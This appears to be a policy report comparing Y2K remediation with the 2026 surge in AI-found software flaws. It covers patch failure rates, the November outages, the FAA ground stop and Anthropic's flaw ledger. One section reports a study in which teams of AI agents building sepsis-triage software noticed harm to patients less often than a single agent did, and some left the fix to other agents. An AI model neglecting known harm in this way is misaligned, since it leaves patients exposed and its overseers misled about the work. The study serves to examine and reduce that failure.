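Suppose AI systems write 10,000 patches, 5 per cent of them are faulty, and checks catch 90 per cent of the faulty ones. Of the 500 faulty patches, 450 go back for more work and 50 reach users with new faults.

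| Patches | Faulty | Checks catch | New faults left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5% | 90% | 50 |
| 20,000 | 5% | 90% | 100 |
| 10,000 | 3% | 90% | 30 |
| 10,000 | 8% | 90% | 80 |
| 10,000 | 5% | 80% | 100 |
| 10,000 | 5% | 95% | 25 |
| 10,000 | 5% | 99% | 5 |

The 3 per cent is Angelo's figure for good programmers. The 8 per cent is roughly what Wang, Pradel and Liu found, although the patches they studied had already passed some tests.

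A small change in the share of faults that the checks catch has a larger proportional effect when that share is already high. Raising it from 90 to 95 per cent halves the number of new faults, while raising it from 50 to 55 per cent would cut the number only from 250 to 225. A drop from 90 to 80 per cent, which a tired reviewer might not notice, doubles the number.

A second check that also catches 90 per cent of faults will leave only 5 of the 50 that the first one missed, provided it is as good at finding those as it is at finding the others. If it catches half of them, 25 remain, and if it looks for the same things in the same way, all 50 do. This is the practical reason to mix methods, such as hidden tests, a proof of memory safety and a human reader, instead of running more tests of one kind.

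Checks also reject some good patches. If they reject 2 per cent of the 9,500 sound ones, 190 real flaws stay open for longer.

Whether the 9,500 good repairs justify the 50 new faults also depends on how much harm each fault does. The repairs would be well worth making if every fault, old or new, did equal harm, but not if the old ones were obscure and a few of the new ones stopped a hospital's computers from starting.

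A team won't know in advance whether its checks catch 90 per cent of faulty patches, but it can estimate the rate by planting 100 faulty patches among the real ones and counting how many are caught. If 20 get through, the catch rate is about 80 per cent, and the team should expect around 100 new faults instead of the 50 it had planned for. The planted mistakes need to resemble those that AI systems make, because even a weak check will catch a patch that is obviously broken.

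## Releasing repairs without causing outages

A patch that passes its tests can still fail once installed, because the computers in daily use are rarely identical to the test machines. They may run older software or have settings that somebody changed years ago and never wrote down. To deal with this, Y2K teams tried to finish early, avoid further changes to repaired systems, and have people on duty in case something failed. Security teams in 2026 often can't wait as long before releasing a patch.

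### How Y2K teams prepared for the rollover

Many organisations froze their systems in 1999, allowing changes only to repair serious faults. A test result applies only to the system as tested, and any later change, even one unrelated to dates, can introduce a new fault. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, helped by promising not to introduce rules between June 1999 and March 2000 that would require major reprogramming. But postponed changes pile up during a freeze and may all go live at once when it ends.

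Wall Street firms also rehearsed the rollover together. American share trades then took three business days to settle, so a trade on Wednesday 29 December 1999 would settle on Monday 3 January 2000. Both brokers, the exchange and the clearing house had to read those dates the same way, and no firm could test that alone.

The Securities Industry Association, the brokers' trade body, held a trial with about 30 firms in July 1998, then a full rehearsal with about 400 over several weekends in March and April 1999. The firms set the clocks on their test systems forward and traded imaginary shares across the new year. Date faults affected well under 1 per cent of the transactions, and the firms responsible had eight months left to correct them. Because the firms followed prepared scripts, the rehearsal tested ordinary trades better than unusual ones.

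Organisations also had to plan for repairs that didn't work. GAO's 1998 guide to contingency planning started from the work an agency had to do, such as paying pensions, because people depend on that work regardless of which program fails. For each core process, the agency needed a backup procedure, a trigger for using it, and someone with the authority to decide. For example, an insurer might plan for its head of operations to extend every expiring policy by a month if the renewals program was still down after two days.

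In October 1999 GAO added its *Day One Planning and Operations Guide*, which covered the last days of December and the first days of January. Each agency had to decide beforehand who would be on duty, which systems and buildings those staff would check first, and where they would report the results. The agency also had to rehearse the schedule.

The agencies sent their reports to the Information Coordination Center in Washington, which the President's Council had set up for about $50 million. Its staff worked around the clock over the New Year weekend and also collected reports from states, industries and other countries. New Zealand reached midnight 18 hours before Washington did, so the staff had most of a day to learn from failures abroad. They could also compare reports from different places and tell the public whether the failures were related.

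### Seven outages in six days

In November 2026 the public had to wait longer for explanations. *AI: 'Vulnageddon' Arrives* (Parekh, 2026) lists seven American outages between 12 and 17 November and describes how talk of a coordinated attack filled social media. It draws on reports by Bloomberg, Reuters and CNN. None of the seven affected organisations blamed an attack.

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
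|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Outlook email and Teams, for more than 24 hours | A bug during routine rerouting of users' traffic |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | The air traffic control network | Installation of a router |
| 13 November | Workday, a maker of business software | Its online service | Not a hack |
| 16 November | Chase | Bank transactions, which slowed down | A software bug |
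| 16 November | United Airlines | About 150 flights, which it held | Equipment tied to the FAA's old network |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Its classified internal network | Patching |
| 17 November | Apple | iCloud, Apple Pay and staff tools | An internal update |

Only the NSA's failure had a clear official link to security patching. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told Fox Business that after serious flaws were discovered in PHP, a programming language used for websites, some systems did not "come back up when you patch them as expected". He said this had happened at the NSA. The agency closed its campus to most staff that day.

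Microsoft was rerouting traffic, which is maintenance but not a security repair. Apple's "internal update" could equally have been a security patch or a new feature. The bug at Chase might have come from a patch or have been there for years. United's delay probably had nothing to do with patching, since the equipment United blamed was involved in the problem that had stopped flights three days earlier.

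### The router in Arkansas

The FAA's failure did the most visible damage. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that at about 3:30 pm Eastern time on Friday 13 November, instability spread across 17 of the 22 centres that direct aircraft between airports. The government stopped departures nationwide, and traffic did not resume until 8:15 pm. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights but said the stop did not directly cause all of them.

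It stemmed from work by L3Harris, the FAA's network contractor, which was replacing a copper line with optical fibre at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. The work had nothing to do with flaws found by AI. *FAA must rethink when upgrades are made after nationwide ground stop* (Silverman, 2026) quotes Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy as saying that the telecommunications provider had forced the change.

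Later evidence suggests that a new router caused the ground stop, although early reports blamed one about 25 years old. The FAA traced the problem to devices made by Juniper and said roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds had destabilised its ageing equipment. On 1 December, FAA head Bryan Bedford blamed a badly installed new router combined with a flaw in the fibre line, according to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026).

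L3Harris instead blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which it said the move to fibre had made worse. The maker of the Juniper device had said earlier in November that the device worked as the installer had configured it. The companies disagree much more about who was at fault than about what happened. In all the recent accounts, a new device flooded an older network. Airways' *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop* reports that Duffy told senators on 2 December that a configuration error and inadequate network monitoring had both contributed.

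Bedford's testimony suggests that somebody should have stopped the installation. Inquisitr's *FAA chief Bryan Bedford says botched router install caused nationwide ground stop* (2026), an article compiled with AI tools from other outlets' reports, says technicians tried and failed to install the device on 21 October. On 13 November the faulty line again made the device hard to configure, and Bedford said the technician "ultimately forced it through". Officials said L3Harris had installed the same kind of device at least 68 times without trouble. That record is a good reason to trust the device, but it is weak evidence that installation would go smoothly at a site with a faulty line where one attempt had already failed.

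The timing was also poor. The FAA generally did such work overnight at its major facilities, but allowed it in the daytime at remote sites because it considered the risk there low. El Dorado is a remote site, but its router was on the same network as the control centres. In any release, the number of systems a change can affect matters more than the size of the site where it is made.

GAO had warned in September that the FAA was modernising at "unprecedented speed" and might disrupt air traffic. The FAA had 11,389 separate project schedules and no master schedule to connect them, and GAO worried that several teams might arrive at the same facility without coordinating their work. The problem in El Dorado had a different cause, but the lack of coordination was still a real weakness, which the Wall Street firms had avoided by agreeing on a single timetable.

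### What banks and the NSA reportedly told Congress

*The Washington Sun*, citing three anonymous sources, reported that bank executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that hurried fixes for AI-found flaws had caused the week's outages. The sources said the fixes had temporarily overwhelmed the systems. The Next Web repeated the story but had not verified it, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*. The fact-checking site Crosscheck rated the claim misleading in *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026) because the official explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA contradicted it.

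Crosscheck was right about the FAA. Its objection is much weaker for the NSA, because Clayton had already blamed patching on television.

The evidence about the banks is less direct. Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase all had outages that week. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, linked both the NSA failure and the "banking outages" to botched patches. Warner's staff were in a good position to know, but they may have relied on the same private briefings as the *Sun*'s sources, in which case the spokesperson's statement doesn't independently confirm the *Sun*'s report.

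Better evidence came on 24 November, when Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, publicly blamed real-time security patching for the recent glitches, as Betz (2026) reports in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*. Moynihan could speak for at least one of the banks involved, but his explanation was also convenient, since rushing to protect customers looks better than carelessness. JPMorgan had said only that it had a software bug.

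On the same day, Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, complained that "no one has fully explained anything", according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026). Clayton had told the House of Representatives the previous week that the failures were separate and came from maintenance and technical changes. His account is the safest description of the week as a whole. Hurried patches very probably caused the NSA's outage and probably some of the banks' trouble, but the *Sun*'s sources were wrong if they meant that such patches caused all the failures.

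### The PHP and Java flaws, and faster patching

About 70 per cent of the world's websites use PHP, according to Parekh. In October 2026, AI tools helped find serious flaws in it, and some commentators called the month "Black October". Hendrix and Faler cite a *New York Times* estimate that about 90 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use Java. News of a serious flaw in Java came on 17 November, the last day of the outages, so patches for it can hardly explain the earlier outages unless some organisations had private notice.

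A flaw in a programming language's own software is more serious than one in a single website because it may affect every program that runs on that software. Thousands of organisations need the same patch at once, and each has to check that its own programs still work after applying it.

Installing such a patch usually means restarting the programs that use it, and sometimes the whole computer. This is risky for a system that has run for months without a restart. In that time, somebody may have changed a setting that does no harm until the next restart, or started a necessary program by hand without setting it to start automatically. Clayton did not describe in detail what went wrong at the NSA, but systems that fail to restart properly after patching would fit this pattern.

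*Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (Reuters, 2026) reported in May that banks with access to Mythos were in some cases patching flaws within days that might previously have waited weeks. The model was finding hundreds to thousands of low- or moderate-severity flaws. The banks could not safely leave these for later, because Mythos was also very good at combining several minor flaws into a serious attack. Two of Reuters' sources expected that banks might have to take systems offline more often.

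By October, Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Even if each fix were as safe as before, eight times as many fixes would include about eight times as many bad ones. The increase for any one customer is probably smaller, since nobody uses all of Microsoft's products. But the fixes may also have become less safe, because testers have less time for each one. Cliff Steinhauer of the non-profit National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff do not always have time to test every update fully.

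### When to test and when to release

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argues that a patch must be deployed as soon as it is available because attackers are already exploiting the flaw, and he accepts that this will "create instability" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Here's a theory for why everything is breaking down*). The journalist Nicole Perlroth reports that attackers now exploit a newly found flaw an average of seven days before a fix is available, which seems to support him. But that average can include only flaws that somebody exploited, and a few more days of testing may be harmless for the rest.

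A made-up example shows how to weigh the two risks. Suppose a breach would cost a company $10 million, and the chance of one is 0.1 per cent for each day the flaw stays open. Each day of delay then costs an average of $10,000, so five days cost $50,000. Suppose also that an outage would cost $5 million, and that five days of testing would cut the chance of the patch causing one from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Testing would then save an average of 1.5 per cent of $5 million, or $75,000, which is more than the delay costs, so the company should test.

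If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the daily chance of a breach might be 2 per cent. Each day of delay would then cost $200,000, which is more than all the testing could save, so the company should release the patch at once. Releasing at once and testing first are equally good when the daily chance is 0.15 per cent.

Companies can also test for less than five days. Most faults that testing can find will probably turn up early, so suppose that one day cuts the chance of an outage to 1 per cent and two days to 0.75 per cent. The table adds the average cost of breaches during the delay to the average cost of an outage.

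| Days of testing | Chance of an outage | Total cost if a breach is unlikely (0.1% a day) | Total cost if a breach is likely (2% a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | 1% | $60,000 | $250,000 |
| 2 | 0.75% | $57,500 | $437,500 |
| 5 | 0.5% | $75,000 | $1,025,000 |

When a breach is unlikely, two days of testing are better than five, though five are better than none. A team that considers only whether to test, and not for how long, will miss this.

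The hardest number to estimate is the daily chance of a breach. CISA's four questions give a rough idea, because a breach must be much more likely through a flaw that attackers already exploit on a system open to the internet than through an unexploited flaw on an internal one. A company may also be able to lower the chance while it tests, by disconnecting the system for two days or blocking outside access to the faulty part. This may turn the urgent case into the ordinary one, and it is worth doing whenever it costs less than the breaches it prevents.

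### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, an organisation installs the patch on a few machines and watches them for a while before patching the rest. This reduces the damage a bad patch can do if testing fails to catch it.

Suppose the company in the example does no further testing, but first installs the patch on 5 per cent of its machines and watches them for an hour. Suppose this reveals 80 per cent of bad patches, and that the cost of an outage is proportional to the number of machines that fail. A bad patch caught in the first hour then costs $250,000 instead of $5 million. The average cost of a bad patch falls to $1.2 million, and with a 2 per cent chance of one, the expected cost falls from $100,000 to $24,000. That saves $76,000, slightly more than five days of testing would. The hour's delay costs about $8,000 even when the daily chance of a breach is 2 per cent, so staging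 is worthwhile in the urgent case as well.

In the best-known example of what can happen without staged releases, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers all at once on 19 July 2024, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the machines could not stay running long enough to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. The company then began to release such updates in stages.

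Staging works less well when machines depend on one another. The FAA was installing its new routers one site at a time, yet a single site disrupted most of the control centres. Before installing shared equipment, the team has to limit what the new device can send to the rest of the network, and somebody has to watch the network during the work. The FAA's network stabilised once L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Texas, so faster detection would probably have shortened the stop.

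If a patch goes wrong, the obvious response is to roll back to the previous version, so the team should keep a copy of that version and practise restoring it. A rollback can still fail if the new program has already saved data in a format the old one cannot read, much as Y2K programs that used two-digit years could not read files with four-digit years. A machine that will not start cannot run an automatic rollback, so someone may have to restore it in person.

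Rolling back a security patch also reopens the hole, and the old version is more dangerous than before if attackers have studied the patch. Before the release, the team should decide what it will do if it has to roll back, such as taking the system off the internet until a corrected patch arrives. GAO wanted the same kind of plan for Y2K, with a trigger and a named person to make the decision.

### Equipment that never gets the patch

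Some devices will never receive the patch, because the supplier has gone out of business or stopped supporting the model, or because the device cannot accept updates. Nadella expects some infrastructure to be "unpatchable", and Lee presumes its owners will have to replace it at great cost.

A patch for newer models can even make these older devices less safe, because it shows attackers where to look. Keeping quiet about the flaw wouldn't protect the devices for long. The security researcher Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, whom Lee quotes, says obscurity used to protect a system for years or even decades, but "now it buys you days". A supplier that publishes a patch should therefore also list the older models with the same flaw, so their owners know to disconnect or replace them.

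Other systems can be patched, but patching them is dangerous. Joe Levy, chief executive of the security company Sophos, compares suddenly fixing an antiquated system to lifting the heaviest weights after six months away from the gym. Lee cites the decades-old COBOL systems that still help the US government collect taxes and pay Social Security. If nobody has changed such a system for years, the staff may no longer know how to restart it or restore its backup. Small, regular updates at quiet times preserve that knowledge and reveal which settings are lost in a restart while there is still time to correct them.

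## Organising, paying for and policing the work

Repairs on this scale need staff, money and somebody who can make reluctant organisations act. In the 1990s several bodies put pressure on organisations at the same time. In 2026 there is less pressure, and much of the work falls to volunteers, whom nobody can order to do it.

### What made organisations act on Y2K

The US government started slowly. From May 1997, OMB made the 24 largest departments and agencies report their progress every quarter, and the first reports showed that 21 per cent of their mission-critical systems were ready. OMB then sorted the agencies into three tiers, according to GAO. Four had shown too little evidence of progress, 12 had made some progress but still worried OMB, and 8 seemed to be on course. In 1998 OMB told agencies in the two lower tiers to report every month, and the Vice President met the heads of the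 slowest agencies.

OMB also set deadlines well before 1 January 2000. In early 1998 it moved the deadline for putting repaired systems into service from November 1999 to March 1999. Only 13 of the 24 agencies met it, but the other 11 still had nine months left.

Congress also publicised agencies' progress. A House subcommittee began grading each agency in 1996, and congressional committees held more than 100 hearings in four years. The Energy Department reported that the grades got the attention of its senior managers. The government's final grade was a B+.

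Private companies did not answer to OMB. The President's Council, which relied mainly on persuasion, set up more than 25 working groups, each covering one sector, such as electricity or telecommunications. The groups worked with over 250 organisations, and the Council published an assessment of each sector every quarter.

Auditors could put pressure on companies to fix their systems. By 1997, Thomas recalls, most audit firms had warned their clients that they would need proof that critical systems would keep working through 2000. An auditor has to judge whether a company can stay in business, and any doubt in the published accounts may frighten lenders and shareholders. The warning therefore reached directors as well as technicians. It also made companies depend on certificates from their suppliers, which let some suppliers force needless upgrades on them.

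Bank supervisors inspected banks' Y2K work and could issue formal orders to those that fell behind. Visa threatened to fine member banks that were not ready for cards expiring in 2000. It needed no new law to do this because banks depend on its card network. The pressure did not prevent every failure. Thomas mentions Racal card machines that broke down in British shops as late as December 1999.

Other countries set up their own bodies, such as Britain's Action 2000, whose budget the government raised from £1 million to £17 million. In December 1998 more than 120 countries sent representatives to a United Nations meeting of Y2K coordinators, and over 170 sent them to the next one in June 1999. Between the meetings, the UN set up the International Y2K Cooperation Center, with World Bank funding, to help governments share what they had learned.

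Pressure would have achieved little without staff and money. American agencies could rehire retired programmers without cutting their pensions. They could also pay bonuses of up to 10 per cent, or 25 per cent with special approval, to keep their current programmers. In October 1998 Congress provided $3.35 billion in emergency funds. OMB reviewed each request, and Congress then had 15 days to consider it. The Treasury said it could not have repaired some of its critical systems without this money.

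### How far to trust the progress figures

By December 1999 OMB put readiness at 99.9 per cent. The figures came from the agencies themselves, so their reliability depended on who checked them. GAO issued more than 160 reports and testimony statements on Y2K, and the Defense Department's inspector general and military auditors issued over 200 more. Some agencies also paid outside contractors to examine their repairs.

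Even so, the percentages overstated the agencies' progress, as the exceptions at Medicare and the shortened lists showed. Restoring the original list cut the early 1999 figure from 79 per cent to 55.6 per cent. The same correction would cut December's figure to about 70 per cent, assuming the list hardly changed in between. This is the harshest reading, because it counts every retired or merged system as a failure. Even on that reading, the share of ready systems more than tripled in two and a half years.

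It is harder to show that oversight caused the rise. Agencies would have done more anyway as the date approached, and many of the officials who praised the oversight had helped to run it. The best evidence comes from organisations that changed course at a particular moment. In January 1998, GAO found that the FAA had no central management for Y2K, no overall strategy and no schedule. The FAA then set up a strong programme office, and by September 1999 GAO considered its progress excellent. The Defense Department dated its turning point to August 1998, when the Secretary directed its leaders to treat Y2K as a major threat to military readiness. In both cases, someone with authority took charge of a problem that many offices had shared.

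### The two laws

Companies had legal reasons to keep quiet about Y2K. Competitors who shared information might break antitrust law, and a firm that called a product safe might face a lawsuit if it was wrong. In July 1998, the Justice Department said that sharing information to solve the problem did not by itself raise an antitrust issue. In October, Congress passed the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which gave firms a limited exemption from antitrust law and protected them from liability for honest mistakes in statements about Y2K. The Act did not protect deliberate lies or excuse a firm whose product failed.

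The President's Council credited the Act with more openness about individual products and repairs. Large telephone companies offered to share information with smaller ones, and electricity industry leaders held regional conferences where local distributors could learn about problems with embedded systems. The head of a technology trade association said the Act had helped businesses work together. This evidence is favourable but not strong, because these witnesses had wanted the law and the Justice Department had already removed part of the fear. The protection also left customers with less recourse if a supplier's reassurance turned out to be careless.

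The Y2K Act of July 1999 governed lawsuits over Y2K failures. Before suing, a customer generally had to notify the supplier and give it up to 90 days to respond and make repairs. The Act limited punitive damages against small businesses, and in most cases a defendant had to pay only for its own share of the harm. It did not cover personal injury claims.

It is almost impossible to tell whether the 1999 Act worked. So little failed that there would have been few lawsuits even without it. It also came less than six months before the rollover, too late to change most repair plans or to prevent the overspending that John Quiggin blames on fear of lawsuits.

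The 1998 Act is the better model for 2026, but it would need a change because publishing an unpatched vulnerability helps attackers, who could not use the Y2K findings that firms posted on the web. A new law should therefore protect private sharing among suppliers, maintainers and large users until a patch is ready. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (1999) had already observed that companies disliked disclosing known weaknesses for fear of losing customers, and in 2000 Congress considered a security bill modelled on the 1998 Act.

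### Who does these jobs in 2026

CISA comes closest to OMB's role, since it sets deadlines for civilian federal agencies. But its directive does not bind states, companies or volunteers, and the agency lost almost a third of its staff in 2025. The Federal Reserve also planned, in late 2025, to cut its bank supervision staff by 30 per cent. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) summarises an article by the cyber policy expert Melissa Hathaway, who wants governments, suppliers and infrastructure operators to coordinate patching nationally and internationally, which would amount to a new President's Council.

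For now, Anthropic makes some decisions that a public body might have made in the 1990s. Through Project Glasswing, it chose who could use Mythos Preview first. Keeping the model from attackers was a good reason to limit access, but hospitals and town councils had no say in the choice. Access has been wider since October, but the experts Todd cites in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* still regard repair as the bottleneck.

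Governments can also cut off access to AI models. The US government banned exports of Mythos and Fable, then lifted the restrictions three weeks later, according to Kobie (2026), in *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws*. Any foreign organisation relying on these models for code repair would have needed another tool in the meantime.

Even with the best access, Bank of America still needed a lot of labour. It added 1,000 outside contractors to 3,000 existing staff because its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, feared it could not deal with all of Mythos's findings quickly enough. CBINEWS's *美国银行为修补Mythos发现的漏洞，招募1000名合同工* (2026) reports that the contractors arrived in the second quarter and were still there in October, though Moynihan expected the cost to fall. He put the cost at more than $200 million, but this included work on the bank's money-laundering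 controls, and he did not separate the two. As a rough guide, 1,000 people working full time at $100 an hour would cost about $50 million a quarter.

A small bank could not pay for anything similar. It usually buys its main software from a supplier and depends on that supplier to find and fix flaws, so quick patches and someone competent to install them would help it more than access to a powerful model.

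### What Anthropic's ledger shows

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. In the version of 2 November 2026, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Only about 4 per cent of the reported flaws had a recorded fix.

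In early September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had counted 2,096 flaws reported and 202 fixed. Over the next eight weeks, the number waiting for a fix more than doubled, while the number fixed rose by 15.

However, the ledger probably understates the repairs. Garrity, of VulnCheck, has found 442 catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, about twice the number marked as fixed in the ledger. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported a higher figure, 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 flaws in 680 projects. The ledger had already listed 5,087 reported flaws on 2 November, so the higher patch count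 may be due more to better records than to a burst of repairs.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside reviewers | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 217 in the ledger, 629 in the later count |
| Fix installed by users | Not recorded |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings. This is unfair to the maintainers and to Anthropic, because most of those findings had never reached a maintainer. The right comparison is with reported flaws, of which maintainers had fixed only one in eight, even on the higher count.

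Anthropic repaired its own systems much faster, and says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in them. Many may have been minor, but Anthropic could also assign its own staff to the work and did not have to wait for anyone else's approval.

### The maintainers' workload

People are the bottleneck at Anthropic too. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (October 2026) reports that the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. Its response was OSS Scanner, which uses its strongest models to run free, regular scans of open-source projects that sign up.

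VulnCheck objects that this moves the checking to the maintainers. Its example is curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Curl's maintainers had assessed 25 of 34 published reports. They decided that 19 of the 25, about three quarters, were not vulnerabilities and that the other 6 were real but of low severity.

That looks very different from the 94.2 per cent of findings that outside reviewers had confirmed for Anthropic. Both figures can be accurate, because maintainers and outside reviewers may disagree about what counts as a vulnerability, and curl is only one project, which many researchers had already searched. But there is also reason to be cautious about the reviewers' figure. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), reviewers had checked 5,008 findings by late August and confirmed 4,576. By November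 the number checked had risen by 1,368 but the number confirmed had risen by 1,433, so somebody must have changed the verdict on at least 65 earlier findings or changed how they were counted.

VulnCheck also found about 1,650 duplicates in the ledger, compared with 2 in September. A duplicate may describe a real flaw, so it does not make the 94.2 per cent figure wrong, but it still takes up a maintainer's time.

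ISRG (2026), the non-profit behind Let's Encrypt, expects well-resourced projects to remove most of their existing vulnerabilities, perhaps up to 95 per cent, by the end of 2026. It is much more worried about projects with fewer resources. Some cannot afford the AI models or lack developers with the time and energy to act on the results. Others can repair their own code but not the components it relies on, or cannot get updates to their users quickly. Some maintainers distrust AI or have other priorities. Where releasing a new version takes a lot of manual work, a stream of security fixes makes burnout worse.

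The money has gone mainly to finding flaws. Anthropic promised $4 million in donations at the launch of Glasswing, compared with $100 million in usage credits. The donations come to about $790 for each of the 5,087 reported flaws, while the Institute for Progress estimates that fixing one costs $3,000.

### Responsibility in teams of AI agents

Maintainers will increasingly give repairs to teams of AI agents, with each agent working on one part of a program. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested what such teams do with a problem that belongs to no single agent.

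In one experiment, the agents had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was meant to catch at least 95 per cent of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 a patient. It was impossible to meet both goals, so the agents had to decide how to balance them. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. All the agents in a team used the same model.

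With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was about 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, but only 1 and 5 points for the two weakest. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models on a second task, which was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. A good result from a single agent, or from a team on another task, therefore doesn't guarantee that a team will do well on a given task.

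The transcripts suggest that teams did worse than single agents because they less often tested the finished program as a whole, and so less often noticed that it was missing sick patients. When agents in a team did notice, they were less likely to fix the problem, and some treated it as another agent's job, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Once the researchers allowed for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, 84 per cent of the single agent's advantage disappeared. This statistical association doesn't prove the cause, and it was weaker in the news task.

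Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and permission to change any file, usually helped, though results were uneven on two models. In the most reliable arrangement, the manager also wrote a document at the start setting out what the whole system had to do to be safe.

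Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, and none of the tasks was a security repair. The sepsis score also favoured caution, since software that treated everybody would have caught every case, but with a ruinous amount of unnecessary treatment. Still, the pattern closely resembles the FAA's position in January 1998, and a safety lead is easy to try. A maintainer could name one agent to test the complete patched program and give it authority to reject any part. A person should still check its work, because the lead runs on the same model as the other agents.

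### A possible organisation

A workable design for 2026 could start with a national coordinator who reports to the head of government, as Koskinen did. The coordinator would set up a working group for each sector, publish progress every quarter and find help for those who fall behind, but would not carry out repairs. Each large organisation would name one executive with the power to delay a release or take a system offline. Someone outside the repair team would check the results.

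OMB raised the main objection in 2000, when GAO wanted a permanent chief information officer for the federal government. According to GAO, OMB argued that Y2K was a finite problem with a fixed deadline, and much simpler than security, where the threat keeps changing. A temporary council might therefore close before the work was done, or a permanent one might become just another office. A two-year term, renewable if the backlog is still growing, would reduce both risks. The permanent role need not be new, because in 2002 Congress created an office inside OMB that largely met GAO's request, as GAO later acknowledged.

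Small organisations would need a shared service. Banks in one region, for example, could jointly pay a team to press their suppliers for patches, test the patches and help install them. A bad patch or a break-in at the service could affect every member at once, so the service should patch its members in stages and never hold standing access to all their systems.

The coordinator should publish the number of fixes installed as its main figure, rather than the number of flaws found. Suppose a model finds 1,000 flaws in one program, maintainers patch 100 of them, and each patch reaches 30 per cent of the machines. In another program of the same size, a model finds 200 flaws, maintainers patch 150, and each patch reaches 80 per cent. The second program then has an average of 120 fixes installed per machine, against 30 for the first, even though five times as many flaws were found in the first.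 Suppliers could estimate installation from the version numbers that machines send when they check for updates.

This measure rewards haste, because an organisation could raise its score by skipping tests, which may cause outages like those in November. The coordinator should therefore publish outages and withdrawn patches alongside the installation figures. It should also report by sector and after a delay, so that attackers cannot use the figures to pick out an unpatched company.

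Maintainers need a fund as well. At $3,000 a flaw, fixing all 5,087 reported flaws would cost about $15 million, less than 0.5 per cent of the emergency money Congress provided for Y2K. AI companies and large users of open-source software could pay into the fund every year. Charging companies for each report would be a mistake, because it would give them a reason not to report the flaws they find.

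However, money cannot quickly produce people who understand the code. Bank of America could hire 1,000 contractors, but a small project may have only two people who can judge a patch, and newcomers take up their time before they save any. The fund should first pay for work that outsiders can do, such as confirming reports, merging duplicates and automating releases. Existing programmes such as Alpha-Omega, which ISRG recommends to projects that cannot afford AI audits, could distribute some of the money.

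Finally, somebody has to set deadlines, because AI-driven repair has no fixed end date as Y2K did. From January 2027, Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for flaws of high and critical severity, instead of the customary 90 days. A shorter period puts pressure on slow suppliers and reflects how quickly attackers can now find the same flaws. But maintainers who could not keep up in 90 days will have no more working hours under a 30-day limit. The 11 federal agencies that missed OMB's March 1999 deadline still had time to recover, but attackers can start working on an unpatched flaw the day a company publishes it.

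The consequences of missing a deadline should therefore depend on who missed it. A volunteer project that is trying to fix a flaw should get help from the fund and more time, unless attackers are already exploiting the flaw and users need a warning. For a well-staffed supplier that does nothing, publication is still the right threat, because otherwise its customers may never learn that they are exposed.

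## What Y2K cost and what went wrong

No organisation tracked Y2K spending worldwide, so every total is an estimate. The estimates still quoted range from about $200 billion to $600 billion. The record of failures is also incomplete, because a company that quickly repaired a fault had little reason to report it.

### The world totals

The best-known cost forecast came from Gartner. *Costs of Y2K*, a lecture slide, calculates it as 225 billion lines of code at about $1.10 a line, or roughly $250 billion. Forecasters expected the price to rise, and at about $2.70 a line the same code would cost $600 billion, a total Gartner also gave in 1996. Neither total was based on recorded spending, and the price per line later fell.

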